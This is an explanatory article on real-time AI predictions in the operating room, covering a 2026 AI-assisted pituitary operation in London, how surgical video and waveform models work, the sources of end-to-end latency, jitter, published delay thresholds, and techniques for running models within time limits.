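# Real-time AI predictions in the operating room: latency, reliability and clinician workload

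## What a real-time prediction in the operating room is

A real-time prediction in the operating room is the output of a computer model that analyses surgical video or patient monitoring signals during an operation, delivered soon enough to affect what a clinician does next. It may identify something in the present, such as an artery in the video, or forecast something in the near future, such as a probable fall in blood pressure within minutes. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses receive these predictions as drawings on the video, alerts or answers to questions, and can choose to ignore them.

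### The London operation of May 2026

In May 2026 surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour from Rhys Hibbert, a 48-year-old man who was losing his sight. The pituitary is a marble-sized gland at the base of the brain, just beneath the optic nerves and between the two carotid arteries. Surgeons reach it through the nose with an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, and work from the picture on a monitor. During Hibbert's operation a computer analysed that picture as it arrived and marked anatomy on a second screen. He woke with much better vision and went back to work within weeks, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*.

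The hospital announced the operation on 27 August as a world first, and *World-first* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) repeated its account of a system that highlighted critical structures at the base of the brain. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the clinical paper that followed in October, gives a narrower account of the system, covering six operations. It does not name the patients, but the first was a 48-year-old man with a pituitary tumour of the larger class, which fits Hibbert. In his operation the model had a single target, the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland and that the surgeon has to open. The model outlined the sella but also marked part of a carotid artery as sella. This is the dangerous kind of error, because the surgeon means to cut into the sella and a torn carotid can kill. The patient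 came to no harm. The surgeon was operating from the ordinary, unmarked picture, and the team was using the system as a teaching aid.

The "world first" claim also needs qualifying. Khan and colleagues note that another group had already used a model in live pituitary surgery, though it drew boxes around structures instead of tracing them. They also note that general surgeons had used live tracing in gallbladder and bowel operations. The charity brainstrust adds that a pituitary tumour is not technically a brain tumour, and that one good result cannot show that the AI caused it. In an article written with The Pituitary Foundation, Hani Marcus, who led the operation, also says that nobody yet knows whether the system reduces complications.

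### Video and waveforms

Two streams of data feed most of these systems. One is video, a series of still images, or frames. The London camera delivered 24 frames a second, each about two million pixels, so the computer had to process about 50 million pixels a second. Keyhole surgery already produces this video because the surgeon needs it to see. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* that nobody has to add a sensor to collect it, which largely explains why so much surgical AI concerns endoscopic operations.

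The other stream consists of physiological waveforms: the heart's electrical activity, the carbon dioxide in each breath, and the pressure in an artery. To record arterial pressure, an anaesthetist places a thin tube in an artery, usually at the wrist, and connects it to a sensor that takes a hundred or more readings a second. This is far less data than video produces. A model needs a stretch of the curve showing the shape of many heartbeats before it can produce anything useful, because a single reading means little.

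Predictions from waveforms go mainly to the anaesthetist, who responds with drugs, fluids or a change in the depth of anaesthesia, usually over minutes. Predictions from video go to the surgeon, whose instrument may be a millimetre from a nerve, and to the people around the surgeon. An assistant can use marked anatomy to follow the operation, while a scrub nurse gains more from knowing which stage comes next and which instrument to have ready. The London researchers first planned to show the output on tablets to residents and nurses but not to the lead surgeon, according to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces. In the operations that Khan and colleagues report, the output appeared on the spare monitor of the endoscope equipment, and three surgeons and a scrub nurse used it.

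### What the model computes

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it on examples that experts have labelled. For each example, a formula measures how far the model's output is from the expert's label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For the London model, two neurosurgical residents traced structures on 2,157 frames from operations on 110 patients, and a senior surgeon checked a sample of their work. Running the trained model on new data is called inference. The London model's parameters stayed fixed during each operation, and the team retrained it between cases.

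In machine learning, "prediction" means any output of inference, including a statement about what is on the screen now. Three tasks are common in surgery, and they differ in how much past data they need and how soon anyone can check the result.

Segmentation assigns each pixel to an organ, a vessel, an instrument or the background. It can work from a single frame, and a surgeon can immediately compare the outline with the tissue if the structure is visible. Accuracy depends heavily on the structure. In videos from 13 patients, which the London team held back from training, the model found 88% of the sella's pixels, and about 85% of the pixels it marked as sella were correct. It found under 14% of the pixels belonging to the carotid arteries, which often lie hidden behind bone. The team left the carotids out of the first version and added them later.

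Recognising the stage of an operation takes more than one frame, since the same instrument may appear in the same cavity during several stages. The review *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery* describes the usual solution, a network that combines the current frame with its predictions for the preceding ones. Researchers have built on this to estimate the remaining operating time. Danyal Khan, the resident who led the London work, told The National that a surgeon wondering whether to move on could also learn that experts in the recorded operations would have started the next phase by then.

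Predicting a coming event is harder still. Mascagni and colleagues describe a trade-off in how far ahead a model predicts. A longer horizon leaves more time to intervene but forces the model to use fainter and more ambiguous cues, while a shorter one allows a more specific prediction that may come too late to help. They found results for events in surgical video only on curated recordings. Prediction from waveforms is more advanced, and hospitals can already buy the Hypotension Prediction Index, a score that warns of low blood pressure. Nobody can check such a forecast when it appears, and if the anaesthetist treats the patient and the pressure holds, it may remain unclear whether the warning was right.

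### The chain from sensor to action

In the operating room, a sensor registers an event in the patient, the system captures the signal, a model makes a prediction from it, a display shows the prediction, and a clinician notices it and acts. Few research models are ever run through all of these steps. In a scoping review that Khan and colleagues cite, only 13 studies of surgical computer vision (12% of the total) reported the real-time capability that live use requires.

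Errors can enter at the sensor, before any computer is involved. Blood, a smeared lens, a different white balance or another make of endoscope can change the pixels while the anatomy stays the same. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a review, describes current models as highly sensitive to such changes. An instrument that crosses the view hides the tissue behind it, which distorted the outline in London. A pressure sensor that hangs 10 cm too low reads about 7 mmHg too high, and an air bubble in the tubing flattens the wave.

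Next, the computer has to get the data. The London team copied the video from the surgeon's monitor, downstream of the equipment that produces the picture, so that a fault in the AI computer could not disturb the surgeon's view. A capture card wrote each frame directly into the graphics processor's memory. The computer was in the operating room and needed no network, which removed one common source of delay. Some delay is still unavoidable because, at 24 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 42 milliseconds, and a movement just after one frame is not captured until the next.

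Inference comes next, and it is the step that researchers time most often. *AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance* (2026) reports a mean inference time of 38.4 milliseconds per frame, excluding data loading and display, for a model that recovers depth from laparoscopic images. Khan and colleagues measured 50 to 100 milliseconds from video acquisition to the drawing of the overlay, so the two figures are not comparable. Neither figure measures the same thing as the usual rule of thumb for "real time", about 30 frames a second, because a system can maintain that rate even when every frame arrives late.

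The display determines what a prediction looks like and when anyone sees it. In London the model's result appeared as a thin outline, because a filled patch of colour would have covered tissue and added to the surgeon's mental load. The outline stayed off until someone pressed a foot pedal. A second pedal brought up a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%", which the software calculated by averaging the model's probabilities over the marked region. The score does not measure accuracy, and a wrong outline can have a high score. The software also smoothed the score over time to stop it flickering, so the value on the screen partly reflected earlier frames.

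To use the outline, the surgeon then has to look across to the second monitor, find the matching spot in the main picture and decide whether to believe the model. This can easily take longer than all the computing, and meanwhile the surgeon's eyes are off the main picture. The London surgeons used the system only while getting their bearings, just before they opened the bone and then the membrane behind it, when they would normally pause to consult other navigation tools. Using it in mid-cut would be different, because once the surgeon acts, the tissue moves and the outline is out of date until the system has processed a new frame.

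### Overlays, alerts and answers

How much a given delay or error matters depends on the form in which the prediction arrives.

A continuous overlay is a drawing on the video that the system renews with every frame. The London outline worked this way once the pedal was down, and so does a system called Eureka. Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026) reported that surgeons at St Mark's, a bowel hospital in London, used Eureka in June 2026. London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *Eureka moment for surgeon* describes how it lays colours over nerves and connective tissue during a bowel resection. An overlay has to keep pace with a moving camera, and an outline that is right in most frames but jumps about in the rest is hard to use. Continuous output can also be words. In *SurgOnAir*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a model that writes a running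 commentary on the operation, and they warn that even slight delays can limit its help or compromise safety.

An interrupting alert appears only when the system detects or predicts an event. During the coiling of a brain aneurysm, a doctor threads fine devices through the arteries into a bulging vessel while watching several screens, and may miss a device that slips. *First-in-human, real-time artificial intelligence assisted cerebral aneurysm coiling* reports early experience with a system that notifies the team of such movements. A blood-pressure warning is also an interrupting alert. A delay of a few tenths of a second matters less for an alert than for an overlay, at least when the event is minutes away. The alert threshold is hard to set, because one that is too low interrupts people unnecessarily and one that is too high misses events.

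When a system answers only on request, the clinician picks the moment, so the risk of distraction is lower. The system needs memory, because a question may concern something that happened an hour ago. The model in *SurgStream* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running record of which instrument did what to which tissue, and condenses it into a summary of each phase. The paper's benchmark of 11,700 interactions tests perception of the current scene, questions about the past and alerts as separate tasks. The gains over earlier models were largest for memory and for questions that the model can answer only later in the video. Requests and alerts can overlap. *SurgStreamer* (2026), evaluated on public recordings, offers monitoring that is both "proactive" and "request-driven", much as a surgeon might ask a colleague to speak up if something happens.

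### Advice and control

All of these outputs are advice. They inform a clinician, but a person still moves the instrument or gives the drug. Brainstrust stresses that the AI used in London neither performed the operation nor made decisions about treatment. In control, by contrast, the software's output drives the device. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) links to an example, a robot with US approval that finds a vein, inserts the needle and draws blood without human help.

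Software can be limited to making predictions even when a surgical robot is in use. Surgeons can use Eureka alongside a robot, for example, but the surgeon steers the robot's arms and the software only colours the image. Predicting and operating may become harder to distinguish, since the American College of Surgeons' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Surgery* expects that AI may also assist with defined tasks in laparoscopic and robotic operations.

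A wrong outline over a carotid artery can injure the patient only if the surgeon believes it and acts on it, so the surgeon can catch an error that an autonomous instrument would act on. But checking the outline takes time, and it works as a safeguard only if the surgeon has attention to spare and a reason to doubt the screen.

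## Latency: how old a prediction is when the surgeon sees it

An outline can fit the frame that the model analysed but be wrong by the time it appears on screen, because the tissue or the camera has moved. The size of the error depends on latency, the time from an event in the patient or on camera to the display of the prediction about it. Engineers often write "end-to-end latency" to make clear that they mean the whole process and not a single step.

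### The sum of the stages

For a system that draws on surgical video, the latency of any one frame is a sum:

latency = capture + transfer + preprocessing + inference + drawing + display

Capture includes the wait for the next frame, which averages 21 ms at the London camera's 24 frames a second. The camera's electronics then take time to turn the sensor's readings into a picture. Transfer moves the picture through cables and a capture card into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), and preprocessing adjusts the colours and shrinks the frame to the size the model accepts. After inference, the drawing step turns a grid of probabilities into an outline and blends it with the picture. The monitor redraws at fixed intervals, so the finished picture waits another 8 ms on average at 60 redraws a second. A frame may also queue between stages, and software that smooths its output over several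 frames adds further delay.

Measuring the total delay takes little more than a camera and a clock. For the University of Pittsburgh study *Understanding Effects of Visual Feedback Delay in AR*, Khan, Zhu and colleagues pointed their system's camera at a screen showing a millisecond timer. They photographed the timer and the system's display together, then subtracted one reading from the other. The delay was about 50 ms for an ordinary monitor and 100 ms for a HoloLens 2, a headset that projects images into the wearer's view. The system contained no AI model, so on the same equipment a model's processing time would add to these delays.

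### Latency and throughput

Throughput is the number of frames a system processes per second, and it can be high even when latency is long. If a pipeline has six stages that each take 33 ms, and each stage starts on a new frame as soon as it passes on the last, the pipeline finishes a frame every 33 ms, or about 30 per second. But each frame takes about 200 ms to pass through all six stages. The number of frames in progress equals throughput times latency, which here is 30 × 0.2 = 6.

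The video from such a pipeline looks smooth, so a spectator would not notice the delay, but a surgeon who moved an instrument would see it move 200 ms later. Adding a second GPU to process every other frame could double the throughput, but it would not shorten the delay. Each frame also stays on the screen until the next one replaces it, so the image the surgeon sees is between 200 and 233 ms old.

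Low throughput increases latency when frames arrive faster than the system can process them. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the model processes 26, the queue grows by four frames every second. After ten seconds, 40 frames are waiting, and a new frame waits about 1.5 seconds to be processed. Designers of live systems therefore discard some frames. *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026) describes an experimental navigation system for robotic surgery. When its ultrasound queue is full, the software discards the oldest waiting frame, which makes the picture slightly jerkier but much more current.

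A developer who calls a system "real-time" may mean either of the two quantities. *Deep learning in real-time image-guided surgery* (2025), a systematic review of 27 studies, found that definitions varied, with the most common being at least 20 frames a second or inference within one second per frame. Some systems that build three-dimensional images needed up to a minute. The review calls for standardised reporting of latency.

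### What published timings leave out

*AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance* reports 38.4 ms per frame, which covers inference alone and was measured under favourable conditions. The test covered 301 consecutive frames, about 12 seconds' worth, on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The input images were 256 by 256 pixels and showed an artificial intestine.

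The paper concludes from this that a surgical display could work to a fixed processing budget, and it compares the model's throughput of 26 frames a second with the usual target of 30. Throughput doesn't measure delay, however. If the missing stages took as long as the Pittsburgh camera and monitor, the depth map would be almost 90 ms old when a surgeon saw it.

*TransGHOST* (Nataraj, Sogabe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can account for only a small share of the delay. It describes software for eye surgery, where an instrument often hides the tissue it is working on. The software finds the instrument in the frame, looks for a frame from the last 0.4 seconds in which the hidden area was visible, shifts and bends that older picture to match the current one, and fills the gap with it. The network that finds the instrument takes 6 to 8 ms when timed alone, and turning its output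 into a usable full-resolution mask brings the step to 13.8 ms. The whole process, from the arrival of a frame to the output of the restored one, takes a median of 51.7 ms. The network accounts for about a seventh of this total, which excludes the delay added by the camera and the monitor.

The gap is wider still in *Navigate Biopsy with Ultrasound under Augmented Reality Device* (2024), which describes software that shows an ultrasound picture in a headset. The picture reached the headset 16 ms after the software obtained it, and the paper calls the system suitable for real-time use based on that figure. The delay from the ultrasound screen to the headset was 122 ms. There is a case for separating the two figures, since much of the difference depends on the hospital's ultrasound machine and capture card, but the doctor doing the biopsy still sees a picture that is 122 ms old.

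In remote surgery, network figures can also leave out most of the delay. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports a test between hospitals 150 km apart. The better line had a communication delay of 4 ms, but the "glass-to-glass" time, from the camera lens to the monitor screen, was 92 ms.

*Real-Time End-to-end AI Surgical Video Workflow* (2025), from the manufacturer NVIDIA, gives a more complete latency figure. The workflow is a reference pipeline, a working example that developers can copy. One model checks whether the endoscope is inside the body, so that the software can blur faces and other identifying details when it is outside. Two more models find and outline the instruments. NVIDIA reports an end-to-end latency of 37 ms on average and 54 ms at most. On average, the hardware takes 21 ms to bring the camera's data to the GPU, more than half the total, and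 the AI application then takes 16 ms.

The maker measured its own demonstration software and reported no percentiles. The maximum equals the sum of the two stages' separate maxima, 28 and 26 ms, so it may have been calculated rather than observed in a single frame. Still, the figures suggest that well-matched equipment can keep total latency near 50 ms with several models running.

### Why averages mislead

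If 99 frames take 40 ms each and the hundredth takes a second, the mean is just under 50 ms, which looks excellent even though the picture froze for a second. Percentiles reveal such delays. Half the frames take no longer than the median, or 50th percentile. The 95th and 99th percentiles describe the slowest frames, the "tail" of the distribution.

Nataraj and colleagues measured their system's latency on recordings of cataract operations on dogs and compared the results with a limit of 100 ms. The median was 51.7 ms and the 95th percentile was 85.5 ms, both within the limit. The 99th percentile was 101.4 ms, so about one frame in a hundred arrived late. In video at 30 frames a second, that would be about 18 late frames a minute, or one every three or four seconds on average.

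The late frames are probably unevenly spaced. Finding the instrument took almost the same time in every frame, and nearly all the variation came from aligning the older picture with the current one. Alignment took 20.3 ms at the median, 46.3 ms at the 95th percentile and 62.6 ms at worst. It takes longer for larger areas, which ranged from about 13,000 pixels for one small instrument tip to 1.35 million when two instruments were far apart. A surgeon working with both hands could therefore get a run of slow frames, probably at a demanding moment.

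An average would also have hidden most of the improvement from engineering work. When the team changed the alignment to sample only the pixels it needed, median latency on a separate set of recordings fell by 5 ms and 99th-percentile latency fell by 16 ms.

The measurements have limitations. The 1.4 ms excess over the limit is smaller than the 2 to 3 ms difference between repeated measurements. The main test set held 178 samples, so the 99th percentile depends on very few distinct images. The GPU had no other work, and the team discarded the first eight passes as a warm-up. A system that takes 52 ms per frame and finishes each frame before starting the next can process only 19 frames a second. To keep up with the camera, it would have to overlap its stages or skip about a third of the frames.

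### Deadlines and jitter

A deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful. Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a system failure. A robot arm controller that receives a new position a thousand times a second has hard deadlines. If the deadline is soft, a late result only loses value. An overlay usually has a soft deadline, since an outline that arrives after 110 ms is only a little worse than one that arrives after 90 ms. An alert about an event minutes away has an even softer deadline.

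Designers can turn a soft deadline into a firm rule. *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* limits the time difference between a video frame and the position data used to draw the overlay on it. Beyond that limit, the software marks the overlay as stale and either freezes it or switches it off. Switching it off seems safer, because a frozen outline over moving video can look current.

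*Hardwired Distributed Processing Units at the Sensor* (2026) notes that in any system with a deadline, the tail of the latency distribution, not the median, determines how much margin is left. The paper describes image-processing circuits whose latency varies by at most 17 billionths of a second, whatever the picture shows. Surgical AI that runs on a general-purpose computer has no such guarantee. A percentile measures how often frames were late in a test, but the next operation could always include a slower frame than any in that test.

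Jitter is variation in latency. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the slowest response time minus the fastest. The NVIDIA team ran five image-recognition networks 50,000 times each while the same computer handled heavy disk and memory work, as it might when logging data or running other programs. One network typically finished in 0.8 ms, but its jitter was 98 ms because the central processor, which starts the GPU's work, stalled on rare occasions. One such stall would use up nearly all of a 100 ms limit without showing up in the median latency.

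The stall occurred even though the team had reserved a processor core for the task. Moving the control loop onto the GPU reduced jitter to below 0.1 ms for all five networks. In a separate test with a live camera and a monitor, this reduced jitter from 4.83 to 0.66 ms. These tests did not use surgical software, but an operating-room computer that records video while running a model could have the same kind of interference. Timings from an otherwise idle machine, such as those for TransGHOST, are therefore probably optimistic.

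A varying delay is harder to allow for than a small constant one, which people can get used to, at least for a while. If an instrument moves steadily while the latency swings between 50 and 100 ms, the outline drawn on the screen drifts back and forth relative to the instrument, even when the model has traced every frame correctly. XRlabs' *Building an ST 2110 Operator for NVIDIA Holoscan* (2026), the company's account of a brain operation in which the surgeon worked from a headset, lists stable latency among its main lessons, though it gives no measurements.

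A display can remove jitter by holding every frame until it reaches a fixed age. If that age were 100 ms with TransGHOST, nearly all frames would appear on time and evenly spaced, but the typical frame would wait an extra 48 ms because a few others are slow.

### From milliseconds to millimetres

When an instrument or a piece of tissue moves, a late overlay trails it by a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. If it moves across the view at 50 mm a second and the overlay is 100 ms late, the overlay appears 50 × 0.1 = 5 mm behind.

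| Speed of movement | Overlay 50 ms late | Overlay 100 ms late | Overlay 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | 0.05 mm | 0.1 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 10 mm per second | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| 50 mm per second | 2.5 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm |

Whether such an error matters depends on the operation. An error of 5 mm is large when the instrument is 1 mm from a nerve. In eye surgery under high magnification, displacements of tens of micrometres matter, so even the smallest error in the table (50 micrometres) is significant. Some studies accept one second of inference as real-time, but a system with that delay would draw a fast instrument's outline 5 cm from the instrument itself.

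The error also varies with the speed of movement. Tissue that slides 1 cm to either side with each breath, 12 times a minute, moves at about 13 mm a second in the middle of its path and stops at both ends. An overlay that is 100 ms late would be off by about 1.3 mm in the middle and by almost nothing at the ends. Camera movement is worse because it shifts every structure in the picture at once. When everything holds still, the error from latency disappears as soon as the delay has passed. This is one reason why the London team's practice of consulting the outline during pauses suits a system with a latency of 50 to 100 ms.

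Distance accounts for only part of the error, because tissue also stretches, folds and catches the light differently. Nataraj and colleagues measured this by filling the hidden area from progressively older frames. With a frame one step old, about 33 ms, the filled pixels differed from the true ones by an average of 2.9 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The difference rose to 3.8 levels with a frame two steps old and 7.4 levels at 0.4 seconds, even though the software realigned the older frame each time. The longest delay had fewer samples, but the pattern was the same in the samples that covered every delay.

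### Delaying the video or letting the overlay lag

The video under an overlay also has latency. The outline appears misplaced by a distance equal to the speed of movement multiplied by the difference between the overlay's latency and the video's. A designer can therefore make the outline fit by delaying the video to match.

In that design, the system holds each frame until its prediction is ready and shows the two together. The outline stays where the model put it on the frame, however fast things move, but the picture lags behind the surgeon's hands. With 100 ms of added delay and an instrument moving at 50 mm a second, the instrument on the screen is 5 mm behind the real one. TransGHOST has to work this way because it alters the picture. XRlabs' surgeon also operated from video that had passed through the computer, so any processing delay held up the surgeon's view of the instrument.

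The alternative is to show each frame immediately and draw the most recent prediction on top. Surgeons then see their hand movements without added delay, but the outline lags behind anything that moves. This works tolerably for anatomy that shifts slowly but poorly for instruments, or for anything while the camera is panning. The surgeon may also find it hard to tell whether an outline is late or wrong.

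The London team used a second monitor, so the surgeon's main view had neither the delay nor the trailing line, but the surgeon had to glance from one screen to the other.

Systems that draw a patient's scan over the live picture must also match each frame to the camera's position, which comes from a separate tracking device with its own timing. *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* timestamps every frame and position reading. The software then estimates where the camera was at each frame from the readings just before and after it, which adds a short delay because it has to wait for the later reading. According to the paper, matching timestamps do not prove that the frame and the position were captured at the same moment. If the two devices' clocks disagree, or one device takes longer to deliver its data before the timestamp is applied, the software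 will treat data from two different moments as simultaneous.

The better design depends on what the surgeon is doing. Live video with a lagging outline has little disadvantage when the surgeon is identifying anatomy during a pause, but neither design is attractive for cutting along a drawn line unless the latency is short.

### Where the limit of 100 ms comes from

Nataraj and colleagues take their limit from two experiments on delayed surgical video. Both are often cited, and neither involved an overlay.

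Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, studied how much delay a surgeon could tolerate when operating on a distant patient. Thirty-four people, from medical students to senior surgeons, used a prototype robot to place its forceps in holes and to handle rope, sticks and rings on a platform that slid from side to side. The team delayed the robot's commands and the returning picture by a total of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 or 300 ms. Each delay was constant, so the experiment did not test the effect of jitter.

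Participants took 13 to 24% longer at 70 ms than with no added delay, depending on the task, and 20 to 27% longer at 100 ms. The slowdown from 70 to 100 ms was not statistically significant, but the further slowdown at 150 ms was. The paper concludes that 100 ms may be acceptable, largely because five senior surgeons with robotic experience were about as fast at that delay as people who had never led an operation were with no added delay.

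Participants always experienced the delays in ascending order, so practice may have masked part of the effect. The quoted figures also exclude the robot's own mechanical delay, which was usually under 100 ms. Kenji Kawashima, an author of both this study and *TransGHOST*, holds stock in the company that made the robot.

The other experiment used ordinary keyhole instruments rather than a robot. In *Effect of video lag on laparoscopic surgery*, Kumcu, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016) had 15 trainees and 14 surgeons do two tasks in a training box with delayed video. Performance and comfort both deteriorated significantly once the added delay reached 105 ms. Completion time was only weakly related to how much the delay bothered participants, so measuring time alone misses part of the effect.

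The figure of 160 ms comes from the same line of work. *Effect of video latency on performance and subjective experience in laparoscopic surgery*, an earlier abstract by Kumcu, Elprama and colleagues, reports a suturing test with 30 surgeons. The equipment's own delay was 55 ms, so an added 105 ms made 160 ms in total. The abstract reports a lower threshold, with performance suffering above 75 ms of added delay, or 130 ms in total. Much of the difference between "100" and "160" therefore reflects whether a writer counts the delay from the camera and monitor.

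The 51.7 ms reported for TransGHOST is added delay, so comparing it with a limit on added delay is reasonable. On equipment like Kumcu's, the total delay would be about 107 ms for the median frame and 156 ms for the 99th percentile.

Later evidence suggests that surgeons' performance declines gradually as latency rises, with no sudden drop at 100 ms. In the Pittsburgh study, 20 surgeons sutured for three minutes inside a box they could see into only through a display, and Khan and colleagues measured the full latency from camera to screen. On the monitor, surgeons placed an average of 8.4 correct stitches at 50 ms, 7.5 at 100 ms, 6.2 at 150 ms and 4.9 at 200 ms. The drop from 50 to 100 ms was not significant, though with only 20 surgeons the study could have missed a modest effect. The number of faulty stitches did not rise, apparently because the surgeons slowed down to protect their accuracy.

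Ophthalmology 360's *Latency doesn’t hurt digital vitreoretinal surgery performance for most users* summarises a test of digital eye surgery that points to a similar range. Users rated a suturing task 60% less usable at 122 ms of latency than at 50 ms, but their ratings at 66 and 90 ms did not differ significantly from those at 50 ms.

Some papers still cite much looser limits. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes a simulator experiment in which 16 medical students judged their own performance at delays from 0 to 1,000 ms. It concluded that delays under 200 ms were ideal and that 300 ms was suitable. The delays increased in steps of 100 ms, so the experiment tested nothing between 0 and 100 ms. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* repeats the view that surgeons hardly notice delays of up to 200 ms. However, the Pittsburgh surgeons did notice delays in this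 range. Of the 19 whose rankings counted, 12 put the 50 ms monitor first among seven combinations of display and delay.

*VISTA* (2026), a test bed for remote surgery, cites a strict target of under 20 ms for remote surgical video. This is an engineering requirement from 3GPP, the body that sets mobile-network standards. The Pittsburgh camera and monitor would have missed it even with no network between them.

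### Whether the limit applies to overlays

All of these experiments delayed the picture people were working from and measured speed, errors and comfort. The results apply fairly directly to a system that holds the video back until the prediction is ready. For such a system, they support keeping the total delay from camera to screen near 100 ms and treating anything above about 130 ms as a real handicap, although the tasks were exercises rather than operations.

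These studies are much less informative about an outline that lags behind live video, because none of their participants had one to follow. In that case, surgeons see their own hands without delay, but the outline may be in the wrong place. Perhaps the closest parallel is *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, in which a remote surgeon instructed another over a delayed link. At 200 ms, the instructors rated the arrangement 3 out of 5, while the surgeons receiving instruction rated it 4.3. Delayed advice may be easier to tolerate than a delayed view of one's own hands, but spoken or demonstrated guidance is quite different from a line drawn over an artery.

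For an outline that trails moving tissue, it makes more sense to limit the distance between them and calculate the allowable delay from that. If the outline must stay within 1 mm of the tissue, it can lag the video by up to 100 ms when the tissue moves at 10 mm a second, but by only 20 ms at 50 mm a second. A surgeon who stops moving before checking the outline can accept a far longer delay than one who follows it while cutting.

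## Running large models within the time limit

A model that works on live video must have low latency and keep up with the camera. At 24 frames a second, a system that handles one frame at a time has about 42 ms for each frame. Larger models tend to be more accurate but take longer to run, so engineers shrink the model, run it more efficiently or run it less often. Most of these choices can reduce accuracy.

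### Smaller networks

A network with fewer parameters does less arithmetic for each frame. In *ATLAS*, de Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2026) built a model in three sizes to outline anatomy and instruments in 14 kinds of keyhole operation. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, the smallest took 3.79 ms per frame, the middle one 6.24 ms and the largest 13.16 ms. The paper's headline accuracy, a Dice score of 0.70, is for the largest model, not the fastest. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

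Shrinking the image also saves time. Halving its width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels and cuts the computation to about a quarter or less. But a nerve that was four pixels wide is then only two pixels wide, and the model may miss it.

A designer can also cap the work done on difficult frames. Nataraj and colleagues found that adding such a cap would cut the 95th-percentile latency of their eye-surgery software by another 6 ms. They left it out because the restored picture was more faithful without it.

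### Compiled models and lower precision

Researchers usually develop a network in software that carries out one operation at a time and stores each result before starting the next. A compiler such as NVIDIA's TensorRT analyses the whole network in advance, merges neighbouring operations and selects the fastest routine for each on a particular GPU. The calculation stays essentially the same, so compiling alone should barely affect accuracy. However, a compiled model may not run on a different GPU, and the team has to retest it after each recompilation.

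Quantisation lowers precision by storing each of a network's parameters in fewer bits than the usual 32. With 16 bits, the GPU moves half as much data and can often do more operations at once. With 8 bits, a parameter can take only 256 values. If the parameters range from −1 to 1, those values are 2/255, or about 0.008, apart, so rounding to the nearest one introduces an error of up to 0.004. These errors can build up across dozens of layers.

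Engineers often choose the range of values that 8-bit numbers will cover by running sample images through the model, a step called calibration. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), a review, notes that quantised models may be more sensitive to distribution shift when conditions in use differ from those in the calibration images. Rounding can also blur the faint patterns that a medical prediction may depend on.

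Two studies from outside advisory surgical AI show how much time these steps save. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) timed a fruit detector on a small embedded computer. *A 2D Image Feedback-Based Autonomous Endovascular Navigation Method* (2026) timed how long a robot that steers itself through blood vessels takes to find catheters and guidewires in images. These timings apply equally to a system that only outlines the instruments.

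| Version of the model | Fruit detector | Catheter and guidewire segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, not compiled | 29 ms | 70 ms |
| 32-bit, compiled | 12 ms | – |
| 16-bit, compiled | 6.2 ms | 32.8 ms |
| 8-bit, compiled | 6.1–6.3 ms | 17.1 ms |

For the fruit detector, compiling made inference about 2.4 times as fast, and switching to 16-bit numbers then doubled that speed with only a small change in accuracy. Going down to 8 bits made it barely faster and reduced accuracy considerably more. In the catheter study, however, using 8 bits nearly halved the time. The gain evidently depends on the network and the chip, so a team needs to measure it on the equipment it will use.

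The catheter team still chose 16 bits. At 15 frames a second, they had 67 ms per frame, and the 16-bit version already ran within that limit. With 8 bits, agreement with the original model's catheter outlines fell from 0.9997 to 0.9854, on a scale where 1 means identical. This 1.4% loss is an average, so it does not show whether the changed pixels were scattered along the catheter's edge or concentrated at its tip.

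### Depth on every fourth frame

Some features of a scene change more slowly than others, so a system can compute them less often. *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (Sarkar, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental overlay for keyhole surgery that uses this idea. The overlay draws boxes around the instruments and the area where the surgeon is working, estimates how far each is from the camera, and warns when an instrument blocks the view of that area.

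A detection network called YOLOv10 finds the boxes in every frame, and a particle filter steadies them. The filter maintains 100 guesses, or particles, about where a box is. For each new frame it does the following:

1. It moves every guess by the expected motion plus some random noise.
2. It gives each guess a weight of e^(−d), where d is the distance from the guess to the box that the network has just found, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
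3. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it discards unlikely guesses and duplicates likely ones.
4. It averages the guesses to get the position of the box.

When smoke hides an instrument and the network detects nothing, the filter keeps moving its guesses along the predicted path, so the box stays on the screen. The filter added only 0.3 ms per frame and raised the paper's measure of overlap over time from 0.41 to 0.61.

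The slowest component is MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single image. When every component ran on every frame, a laptop GPU took about 70 ms per frame (14 frames a second). Running MiDaS on only every fourth frame cut the mean to 25.9 ms (38.7 frames a second). Without depth estimates, a frame took 17.8 ms.

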